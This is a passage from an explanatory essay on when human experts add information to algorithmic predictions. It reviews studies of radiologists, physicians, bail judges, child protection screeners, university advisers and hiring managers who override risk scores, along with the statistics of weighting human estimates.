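Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in chest X-rays. They used eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition, all trained on 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists had labelled a separate set of 500 images. The majority view of five was treated as the correct answer, and the other three were compared with the models. Over all 500 images, there was no statistically significant difference in performance between the radiologists and the models.

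The groups were easy to find because there were only eight models. All eight classified 148 images, or 29.6% of the total, as showing a collapse, so their outputs did not distinguish between these patients. On this group, all three radiologists scored higher than every model on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between a set of yes-or-no judgements and the truth.

| | Collapses correctly reported | Healthy lungs correctly cleared |
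|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

A radiologist only had to do slightly better than chance to beat the models on correlation, because giving the same answer for every image produces a correlation of zero. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. The models predicted a collapse for every patient, so they made 42 errors. The first and third radiologists made 41 each, and the second made 51.

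The radiologists' judgements still carried information, but that information would change few decisions. Patients had a collapse in 89 of the 113 cases (79%) where the first radiologist reported one, and in 17 of the 35 cases (49%) where she reported none. A hospital that treats any patient whose risk is above 20% would treat all 148, whatever she reported. Her opinion would change the decision only for an action whose threshold lies between 49% and 79%.

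The radiologists had no private information in the sense used here, since they and the models saw only the image. They read it differently, and a better model might learn to read it their way. The "truth" was the opinion of five other radiologists, so part of the tested radiologists' advantage could also be a shared professional habit. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions in the data, fluid around the lung and consolidation, where at least two of the three radiologists beat the models on a sizeable minority of patients. The remaining two conditions had too few cases to tell.

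*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, the other 2024 paper by Alur and colleagues, returns to the bleeding patients. They set aside 724 patients for testing. The other 2,893 fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, and most groups had only a handful of members, which made exact matching impractical for learning which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. Grouping patients whom no small decision tree could tell apart reduced the 669 groups to seven. Among the test patients, the physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these seven groups.

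The physicians had passed ExpertTest with a p-value below 0.001, but adding their decisions to the predictions only reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. The 95% intervals around the two figures overlap heavily, but comparing intervals can miss a real difference between two methods tested on the same patients, and a larger test might find a real gain of about 5%. With thousands of patients, a test can detect information that is too slight, or applies to too few people, to improve the predictions much.

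### How much weight a human estimate deserves

If an expert does have extra information, the next problem is how far to move the model's prediction towards hers. Suppose that both give a number, such as the length of an operation, and that neither is biased. Let σ_m and σ_h be the standard deviations of the model's errors and the human's, ρ the correlation between their errors, and w the weight on the human estimate. The combined estimate is (1 − w) × model + w × human, and its mean squared error is

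(1 − w)²σ_m² + w²σ_h² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_mσ_h

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ_m² − ρσ_mσ_h) / (σ_m² + σ_h² − 2ρσ_mσ_h)

Take a model with σ_m = 2 and a less accurate person with σ_h = 3. The model's own mean squared error is 4.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Best weight on the person | Error with the best weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
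| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |

If the errors are unrelated, the person's estimate should get almost a third of the weight, even though her squared error is more than twice the model's. But her estimate quickly becomes less useful as the correlation rises, and it adds nothing when ρ reaches σ_m/σ_h, which is 2/3 here. Above that point the best weight is negative, so the combined estimate should move away from hers. A plain average, which people often settle on, beats the model only if ρ is below 0.25.

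The model's and the person's errors are rarely unrelated, because both usually use much of the same data and unforeseeable events affect both predictions. Suppose that 3 of the model's 4 units of squared error come from chance in the outcome. The same chance is part of the person's error, so the correlation between their errors is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5 even if all their other mistakes are unrelated. That alone reduces the person's weight to 0.14.

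The formula also separates the two equally inaccurate experts in the invented example, giving a weight of 0.21 to the one who reacts to U and exactly zero to the one who ignores it. The weight w is the slope from a regression of the model's error (outcome minus prediction) on the disagreement (human estimate minus prediction). A person therefore gets a positive weight if the outcome tends to fall on her side of the prediction when she disagrees. An organisation with a few hundred past cases can run this regression in a spreadsheet, if people wrote down their own estimates before they knew the outcome.

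Asking people directly how they would adjust the algorithm's prediction may also work. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, describe research by Ibrahim and colleagues on predicting how long surgery will take. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend giving the algorithm a person's adjustment for private information instead of her complete forecast, because the forecast also contains her errors in weighing facts the algorithm already has.

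Giving a person's judgement a fixed weight works badly for rare exceptions such as a broken leg. The friend's opinion about the cinema should count for almost everything on ten evenings and for nothing on the rest, but a fixed weight makes it count equally on all 1,000. Sorting cases into indistinguishable groups lets the weight vary, but only with the recorded data, which don't show whose leg is broken. The person therefore has to say when she has found a real exception, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians do this too freely.

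### What a passed test leaves open

All these methods need outcomes, but some decisions reveal the outcome only when the official chooses one of the two options. In ExpertTest, a pair is informative only if the official treated the two people differently and their outcomes differed. For a bail judge, such a pair would be one defendant who was released and one who stayed in jail. Nobody knows whether the jailed defendant would have missed court, so the test can't run on the judge's decisions. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it also affects lenders who turn down applicants and employers who reject candidates. A court could instead ask judges to write down a risk estimate for every defendant and test the estimates for those released. But judges release the people they consider safe, so the result might not hold for those who stayed in jail.

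Passing the test also doesn't show that a hospital should let physicians override the score freely. The test detects whether the whole set of decisions contains some outside information, but not which physicians have it. A skilled minority could produce the result for everybody, which matters a great deal for judges. The test also doesn't count the decisions a physician gets wrong for reasons unrelated to her private information. The friend who looks out for tiredness as well as broken legs could pass ExpertTest, given enough evenings, and still make more errors than the formula. Alur and colleagues therefore treat outside information as a necessary condition for complementarity and leave open how to use it. One option is to ask for the physician's judgement only in the groups where it has helped before.

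A physician's private information shrinks as models take in more kinds of data. If she types in her notes that a patient takes warfarin, a common blood thinner, a model that reads text can use that fact too. A model can also use what a patient says if the hospital records the conversation and gives the model a transcript.

Another experiment in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* shows how an apparent human advantage can come from a limit on the model's inputs. People looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve the puzzles in an escape room, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The model received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of human guessers, yet the human guesses added information in every subset of photographs that small decision trees couldn't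 tell apart. But the people saw the whole photograph, and a model that could process the image might have picked up whatever they were reacting to, perhaps smiles or slumped shoulders.

In the invented example, if someone starts recording U and gives it to the model, the model's mean squared error falls from 1.33 to 1. The best weight on the first expert falls from 0.21 to zero, even though her predictions are as good as before. Alur and colleagues extend their guarantee to free-form notes by having a second model turn the notes into a prediction. The physician still contributes what she observed, but she no longer decides how much it matters. This division of labour fits the finding of Kuncel and colleagues that people are better at collecting information than at combining it.

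How much more data can help a model depends on why it lacks what a person knows. A model can use a medication list only if somebody has asked the patient what he takes. Some facts are too recent to be in the record, such as a leg broken this morning. Others are recorded but too rare for a model to have learnt what they imply, and then more kinds of data won't help much without more cases.

A person may have something to add even when she knows no facts about the case that the model lacks. Chen and colleagues study a petrol station manager who follows a pricing algorithm but caps the price. If the algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon and her cap is $5.00, she charges $5.00. They prove that such a cap usually brings no benefit when the algorithm approaches the best price as its data grow. The cap can help, even with plentiful data, if the algorithm ignores a competitor's prices, assumes the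 wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records. Only in the first case does the manager know something the algorithm does not. In the other two, she guards against a faulty model.

A hospital that installs a model with more inputs can't rely on a test of its physicians against the old score. It can repeat ExpertTest fairly easily by pairing patients who get nearly the same prediction from the new model, instead of patients with identical records. Alur and colleagues paired patients this way using the bleeding score, and physicians admitted the right patient in 71 of 76 informative pairs. Physicians would find it harder to improve on a model that used age, medicines and their own notes.

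## Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges decide thousands of similar cases, and within months it is clear whether each released defendant came to court and stayed out of trouble. The judges' overrides are still hard to check because these outcomes are missing for everyone they jailed, which is known as the selective labels problem.

### The outcomes nobody sees

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) attributes the selective labels problem to the data coming from the same decision system the researcher hopes to improve.

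Suppose a model would release 100 defendants with low scores. A judge releases 80 of them, and eight of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. If all 100 were released, as the model recommends, the misconduct rate would be between 8%, if none of the 20 jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and 28%, if all of them would have. An estimate of 10% assumes that the 20 are just like the 80, and therefore that the judge knew nothing useful when she chose whom to jail.

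Such wide limits can make a study useless. Angelova and colleagues tried the two extreme assumptions on their bail data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the model could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The remedy is to study a court where chance largely determines which judge gets which defendant, such as one where judges work rotating shifts. Strict and lenient judges then see similar groups of people, so the lenient judges' cases show how some of the people whom strict judges jail would have behaved. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-score defendants, and 10% of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 11% of those commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 12% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the model released all low-score defendants. The estimate is more reliable when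 some judges already release nearly everyone, because the line then extends only slightly beyond the data.

### Comparing judge and model at the same release rate

Even with every outcome known, a simple comparison of misconduct rates would mislead, because a judge can lower hers just by jailing more people. Suppose that 100 defendants include 20 who would commit misconduct. Six of the 20 are among the 60 defendants whom the model ranks as safest, four are among the next 20, and ten are among the last 20. The court's rule is to release the safest 80, so the model's misconduct rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. Three judges see identical groups:

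| | Released | Misconduct | Judge's rate | Model's rate at the same number released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| Judge B | 80 | 8 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Judge C | 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 10% |

All three have a lower rate than the model's 12.5%, but only Judge B predicts better than the model. Judge A ranks defendants as well as the model does and has a stricter threshold. Judge C is a worse predictor whose strictness hides her mistakes. Angelova and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a judge's discretion as

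ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − model's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

A positive ΔM means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. If she overrides only because she prefers a different threshold, ΔM is zero.

### A model against New York's judges

An influential earlier study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), compared a model with judges who had not seen its predictions. It used records of 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. The model predicted who would miss court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.

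The researchers dealt with missing outcomes partly by starting from the lenient judges' cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The model picks ten more defendants to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80. This method can only test a model that recommends jailing more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate a policy for the whole city, the researchers also had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records.

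In the simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in these results mainly means missed court dates. Both figures are for a court that always follows the model, so they don't show what happens when judges see its predictions and can override them.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' own release decisions. Using this model to choose whom to release produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. Goldberg had found the same with clinical psychologists in 1970. Unlike the psychologists, who worked from test scores, the New York judges could react to many other things, such as the defendant's appearance and what the lawyers said in court. The model's better results suggest that these reactions added more noise than information.

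### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw a model's output. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The model scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, which happened in about 16% of cases.

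Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The recommendations still influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

The main results appear below, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Estimate | Approximate range |
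|---|---|---|
| Rise in misconduct at equal release rates | 2.4 percentage points | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Judges who did worse than the model | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 42% to 97% |

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the model. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version of their paper, where they also state that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The more detailed numbers here come from their 2023 working paper.

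A rise of 2.4 percentage points is 15% of the average misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues calculate that judges could prevent about 300 offences a year by following the model while keeping their release rates the same.

The comparison with random release is the most surprising result and also the least certain. A judge who followed the model in most cases and decided the rest at random should still do somewhat better than random release. To do worse, she has to jail people who are, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those she releases. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. Because judges released 83% of defendants, these estimates imply a rate of only about 9% for the people they jailed.

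But the 14.7% is an extrapolation, with a range of roughly 12.7% to 16.7%. If the true figure is 16.7%, the implied rate for jailed defendants rises to about 20%, and the judges as a group would do better than a lottery. The claim that most judges would do better with a random number generator is therefore risky to repeat without qualification.

The finding that most judges did worse than the model is more secure. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis, this time extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assuming the best and worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the model. A more sophisticated model, built like the one for New York, beat 95% of the judges.

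Judges' results were also fairly stable. Among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of a judge's cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after adjustment for chance. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify the best 10%, so it can't simply let those judges override the model and stop the others from doing so.

### What the better judges did differently

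To look for reasons, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a "low-skill" group, each with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the model, and a "high-skill" group containing the rest. The "high-skill" label is loose, since it would include a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse than the model. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the model's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above it.

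The two groups overrode the model equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the model used, such as criminal history. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear difference among several characteristics the researchers tested, and it could be a coincidence.

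As in New York, the researchers then built models of the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. The models of the two groups performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In terms of the lens model, the high-skill judges' departures from their usual weights contained information about the outcome, while those of the low-skill judges mostly added noise.

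Angelova and colleagues offer what they call suggestive evidence on the reasons for this difference. Part of it comes from the report that judges receive on each defendant, which lists the scores along with facts that the model doesn't use, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and the details of the charge. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct.

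Low-skill judges also reacted more to other people's cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. High-skill judges showed no detectable change. Across all judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. This is occasion noise, because a defendant's chance of release depended on whether his hearing came just before or just after somebody else's.

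Finally, 28 of the judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to impose monetary bail, which a defendant must pay to be released. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to give above-average weight to mental health, substance abuse, financial resources and similar factors, and 19 points less likely to give such weight to demographic facts, mainly race. With so few judges, both differences are at the edge of statistical significance, and judges' answers about race may not match their decisions.

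The judges' orders fit these answers. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to impose monetary bail. Setting bail requires guessing what the defendant can afford, and a wrong guess may keep a low-risk person in jail. High-skill judges were 9.3 points more likely to set conditions related to drugs or alcohol and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision.

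Angelova and colleagues interpret this as better use of private information, but the judges' orders could also explain it. If drug treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, defendants whose judges order it will commit less misconduct, even if those judges are no better at predicting who is dangerous. The judges would be choosing better actions, which the model can't do because it only recommends release or jail. In that case, a court would gain more by improving its release conditions than by teaching judges to predict.

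The private facts in the reports also explain little of the high-skill judges' advantage. When the researchers added these facts to their model of these judges, its predicted misconduct rate hardly changed. This is puzzling because judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing, which is held by video and lasts less than five minutes. The best judges therefore probably gain little of their advantage from talking to the defendant. They may combine the facts in the report in ways that the researchers' model missed, in which case a better model might learn to do the same.

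### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city received the scores, so these results don't show whether judges decide better with a score than without one. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a defendant, including age and criminal history, to score the risk of missing court, a new crime and a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the scores and recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the rest. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without a deposit.

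In a first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a slightly updated dataset of 1,891 first arrests to test whether the decisions became more accurate.

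Random assignment solves the missing-outcome problem here. In two groups of 1,000 defendants, for example, 750 in each might commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these 750 without the scores and to 620 with them, she demands cash unnecessarily from 150 people in the first group and 130 in the second. The researchers can see only the 600 and the 620, because they don't know how the others would have behaved without cash bail. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the number of unnecessary demands must fall by 20 whether the number in each group who would commit no new crime is 750 or 800.

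In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when she could see it, but her error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning of violence, which reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

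They then compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations alone. Following the recommendations would have meant requiring cash unnecessarily from more people, without clearly reducing the number who committed a crime after release. This seems to contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city, where the model beat nearly all the judges.

Much of the conflict may come from the choice of comparison. The Wisconsin analysis evaluates the formula's recommendations at their existing threshold, which was stricter than the judge's. In 20.7% of all cases the judge decided without the scores, she gave a signature bond when the formula would have recommended cash, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. She did the opposite about half as often. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary demands for cash, even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does. The county might fix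 this by changing the formula's cut-offs.

The judge's advantage also depends on how bad each of the two errors is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found her clearly better than the recommendations only if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Under the threshold formula, a ratio of 1.78 means demanding cash only when the chance of a new crime is above 1.78/2.78, or 64%, which many courts would find too lenient. At lower ratios, the data don't clearly show whether the judge or the recommendations are better.

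They also used Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases using the same inputs as the score, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. The analysis covers only about 40% of the trial's cases, so they present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of studies on bail, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most. Judges often override the scores, and few studies show when this helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to do better.

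### Mistakes or different aims?

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may know exactly how risky the defendant is but have another reason for the release. The clearest example comes from sentencing in Virginia. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the introduction of a risk score there. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

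Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to the judges' treatment of young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score. But courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency, because young people seem less to blame. Judges in Virginia continued to give young defendants shorter sentences than their scores suggested. To an analyst who counted only later crimes, this leniency would look like prediction errors. They warn that earlier studies may have overstated judges' mistakes for this reason.

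The objection is weaker for bail. A sentencing judge may legitimately consider blame, deterrence and rehabilitation, but bail judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges might still have pursued other aims, so the researchers checked for this in several ways.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes separately, so the results probably can't be explained by judges caring more about violence than about missed dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the model.

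A willingness to accept more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness doesn't explain the less accurate judges' poor results. The researchers measured the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the model, but they tended to be the more accurate judges.

A third check compared judges with the model within subgroups of defendants, divided by race, age, education or severity of charge. If a judge were simply lenient towards the young, as judges were in Virginia, she should do about as well as the model among defendants of similar age. But in every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the model.

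These checks can't detect an aim that depends on facts nobody recorded. A judge might release a man because he is the only person who can look after his children, even though she thinks he may well miss court. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have such aims, the results show that they fail to do what the law requires, but not necessarily that they predict poorly. But it is hard to find a respectable aim that would lead judges to jail more people in the few shifts after an unrelated violent crime.

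Judges may also be protecting themselves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. This fits Albright's finding that a recommendation can reduce the consequences of a mistake for the judge who follows it. Some overrides therefore depend on the timing of elections, which has nothing to do with the defendant.

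The economist Ashesh Rambachan takes a more cautious approach, testing whether judges' choices could be consistent with accurate predictions under a wide range of possible aims. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city because it is a minimum and concerns different judges. It is also a safer kind of estimate of how many judges predict badly. The 90% measures how many do worse than the model at the one task the law gives them.

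## Overrides in child protection, hiring, medicine and sales forecasting

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the model they overrode. Child protection workers have a better record with similar scores. They also have an obvious source of information that the model lacks, because they have just heard what a caller says is happening to the child.

### The fault in Allegheny County

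When someone phones the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict whether a child will be placed in foster care or reported again. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" screen-in, but a screener can still decline to investigate if her supervisor agrees.

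After the launch, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so screeners saw incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to find out whether screeners had followed the incorrect ones. They used 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017 in which the law left the decision to the screener.

The tool clearly influenced screeners. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. But screeners investigated only 66% of the cases that the tool displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those it mislabelled as mandatory. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case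 for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second.

So screeners' decisions partly made up for the fault. The standard of comparison is the tool's correct score, so this doesn't show that screeners predict better than the tool when it works. They also didn't need private information, because the county's data system still showed them the correct records, which they had learnt to read before the tool existed. Newer staff without that experience might not do as well.

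Screeners may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. If alarming calls tend to concern families with long records, a screener who reacted mainly to the call would investigate more of the families with understated scores, even if she never checked a record. That would protect a child when the caller is specific, but not when the call is vague, which is when the county most wants screeners to use the score.

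### Did screeners narrow the racial gap?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of the same county's screeners with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners who used the tool had a gap of 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

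| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, screeners with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, screeners with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about the gap held up, but the accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate. Accuracy is hard to define here anyway, because the decision to investigate can bring about the outcome that the tool predicts if the investigator finds a reason to remove the child. Screeners told the researchers that they didn't see predicting those outcomes as their job.

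Screeners narrowed the gap only in comparison with a hypothetical county in which the tool decides alone. In the corrected data, the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool arrived, so it barely changed. The hypothetical tool would also have investigated 58% of all children, whereas screeners investigated about 47% of Black and white children combined. As with judges who have different release rates, part of the difference may come from how many people each would select. A smaller gap also doesn't show that decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation.

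### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided several of these problems by running a randomised trial and measuring outcomes outside the child protection agency. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide together which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but didn't use the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

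The researchers linked the children to hospital records for the whole state. This largely solves the missing-outcome problem, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not the county investigated. They combined six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.10. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, with a range from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The evidence of a benefit is good, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

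Teams that saw the score did not investigate more children overall, or more high-scoring children. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children who scored 20 but whom the team did not investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

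Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. Notes from the meetings fit this account. Teams with the score were 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5% more likely to use words that contrast present and past events, such as "new" and "prior". The benefit was also concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the researchers call this evidence suggestive, and they can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider the family's past.

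They also conclude, with less certainty, that teams with the score would outperform the score alone. State law ruled out a trial in which the score decided, so they simulated one that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favour, that children whom only the teams would have investigated would be no worse off without a visit. Even so, the teams did slightly better than the simulation for realistic effects of an investigation, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial shows that teams do better with the score than without it. They plausibly also beat the score alone, which would be half of what complementarity requires, but the evidence for this comes from a simulation.

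The trial also complicates the findings from Allegheny County, where human judgement seemed to keep the tool's recommendations from increasing investigations of Black families. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this difference disappeared when teams could see the score. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so this result needs repeating.

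### What two thirds of advisers' interventions means

University advisers, like social workers, both predict what will happen to someone and choose what to do for them. In one case, a student told her adviser that a medical condition kept her from walking far, and the adviser built a timetable from classes in nearby buildings. A model that predicts dropout has no input for that information.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for such knowledge in the records of Georgia State University's advising trial, in which a programme of alerts and intensive advising raised graduation rates. For an adviser's action to count as "expertly targeted", they require three things:

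- the action helps the student;
- the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm can't see;
- that same fact is why the action helps this student more than it would help others.

They couldn't test this definition directly, because they prove that data on actions and outcomes alone can never establish it. An action that helps can produce the same records as an unseen fact that affects both the action and the outcome. They therefore used an adapted ExpertTest, which pairs students with similar records and swaps the advisers' actions between them. Of the 20 kinds of action that advisers had logged, five were related to students' later grades or enrolment in ways that the students' recorded data couldn't explain.

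Those five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, or 67%, which is the source of the two-thirds estimate. The estimate counts every action of a kind that passed the test. If advisers corrected 1,000 timetables and used private information for 50 of them, all 1,000 could count. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how many actions were expertly targeted. That number could be lower, but it could also be higher, because the test can miss private information behind the other 15 kinds of action, especially the rarer ones.

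The test may also treat information as available only to advisers when an algorithm could easily use it. The recorded data were mostly facts from the time of enrolment, such as school grades and family finances. An adviser who reacted to a course the student failed last term would be using information outside those data, but any early-warning system could include it.

Three of the five kinds of action, including advice about problems with progress towards a degree, were associated with lower grades. Schechtman and colleagues suggest that advisers had spotted students in trouble. That is more likely than the advice doing harm, but the test can't distinguish the two. Advisers' notes show them responding to money problems, career plans and family circumstances, so it is credible that private information guided some of their actions. How much this information contributed to the higher graduation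 rate is unknown, because the trial randomly assigned students to the whole programme, and every adviser in it was free to use her judgement.

### Managers who hire against the test

In hiring, more frequent overrides have been associated with worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The details below are from the 2017 revision of their working paper, which covers 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

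Half of the workers who left these firms did so within 99 days, although the firms spend weeks training them, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed substantially longer than comparable workers hired before it. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The test probably separates applicants better than these differences suggest, because a manager who hires a red applicant has presumably seen something she likes.

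Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the scores of the applicants available to them. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Nor were the managers accepting shorter tenure in return for higher productivity, since exceptions didn't go with higher hourly output among the quarter or so of workers for whom the firms recorded it.

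The main weakness is that the data show who was hired but not who received an offer. If a green applicant turns the job down and the manager hires a yellow one, this looks like an override. A manager in a town with many better employers would seem to make many exceptions and would also lose staff quickly, even if she had misjudged no one. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing similar pools of applicants, but they did not randomly assign discretion. Their result also concerns managers' averages, so some exceptions may still have been well informed.

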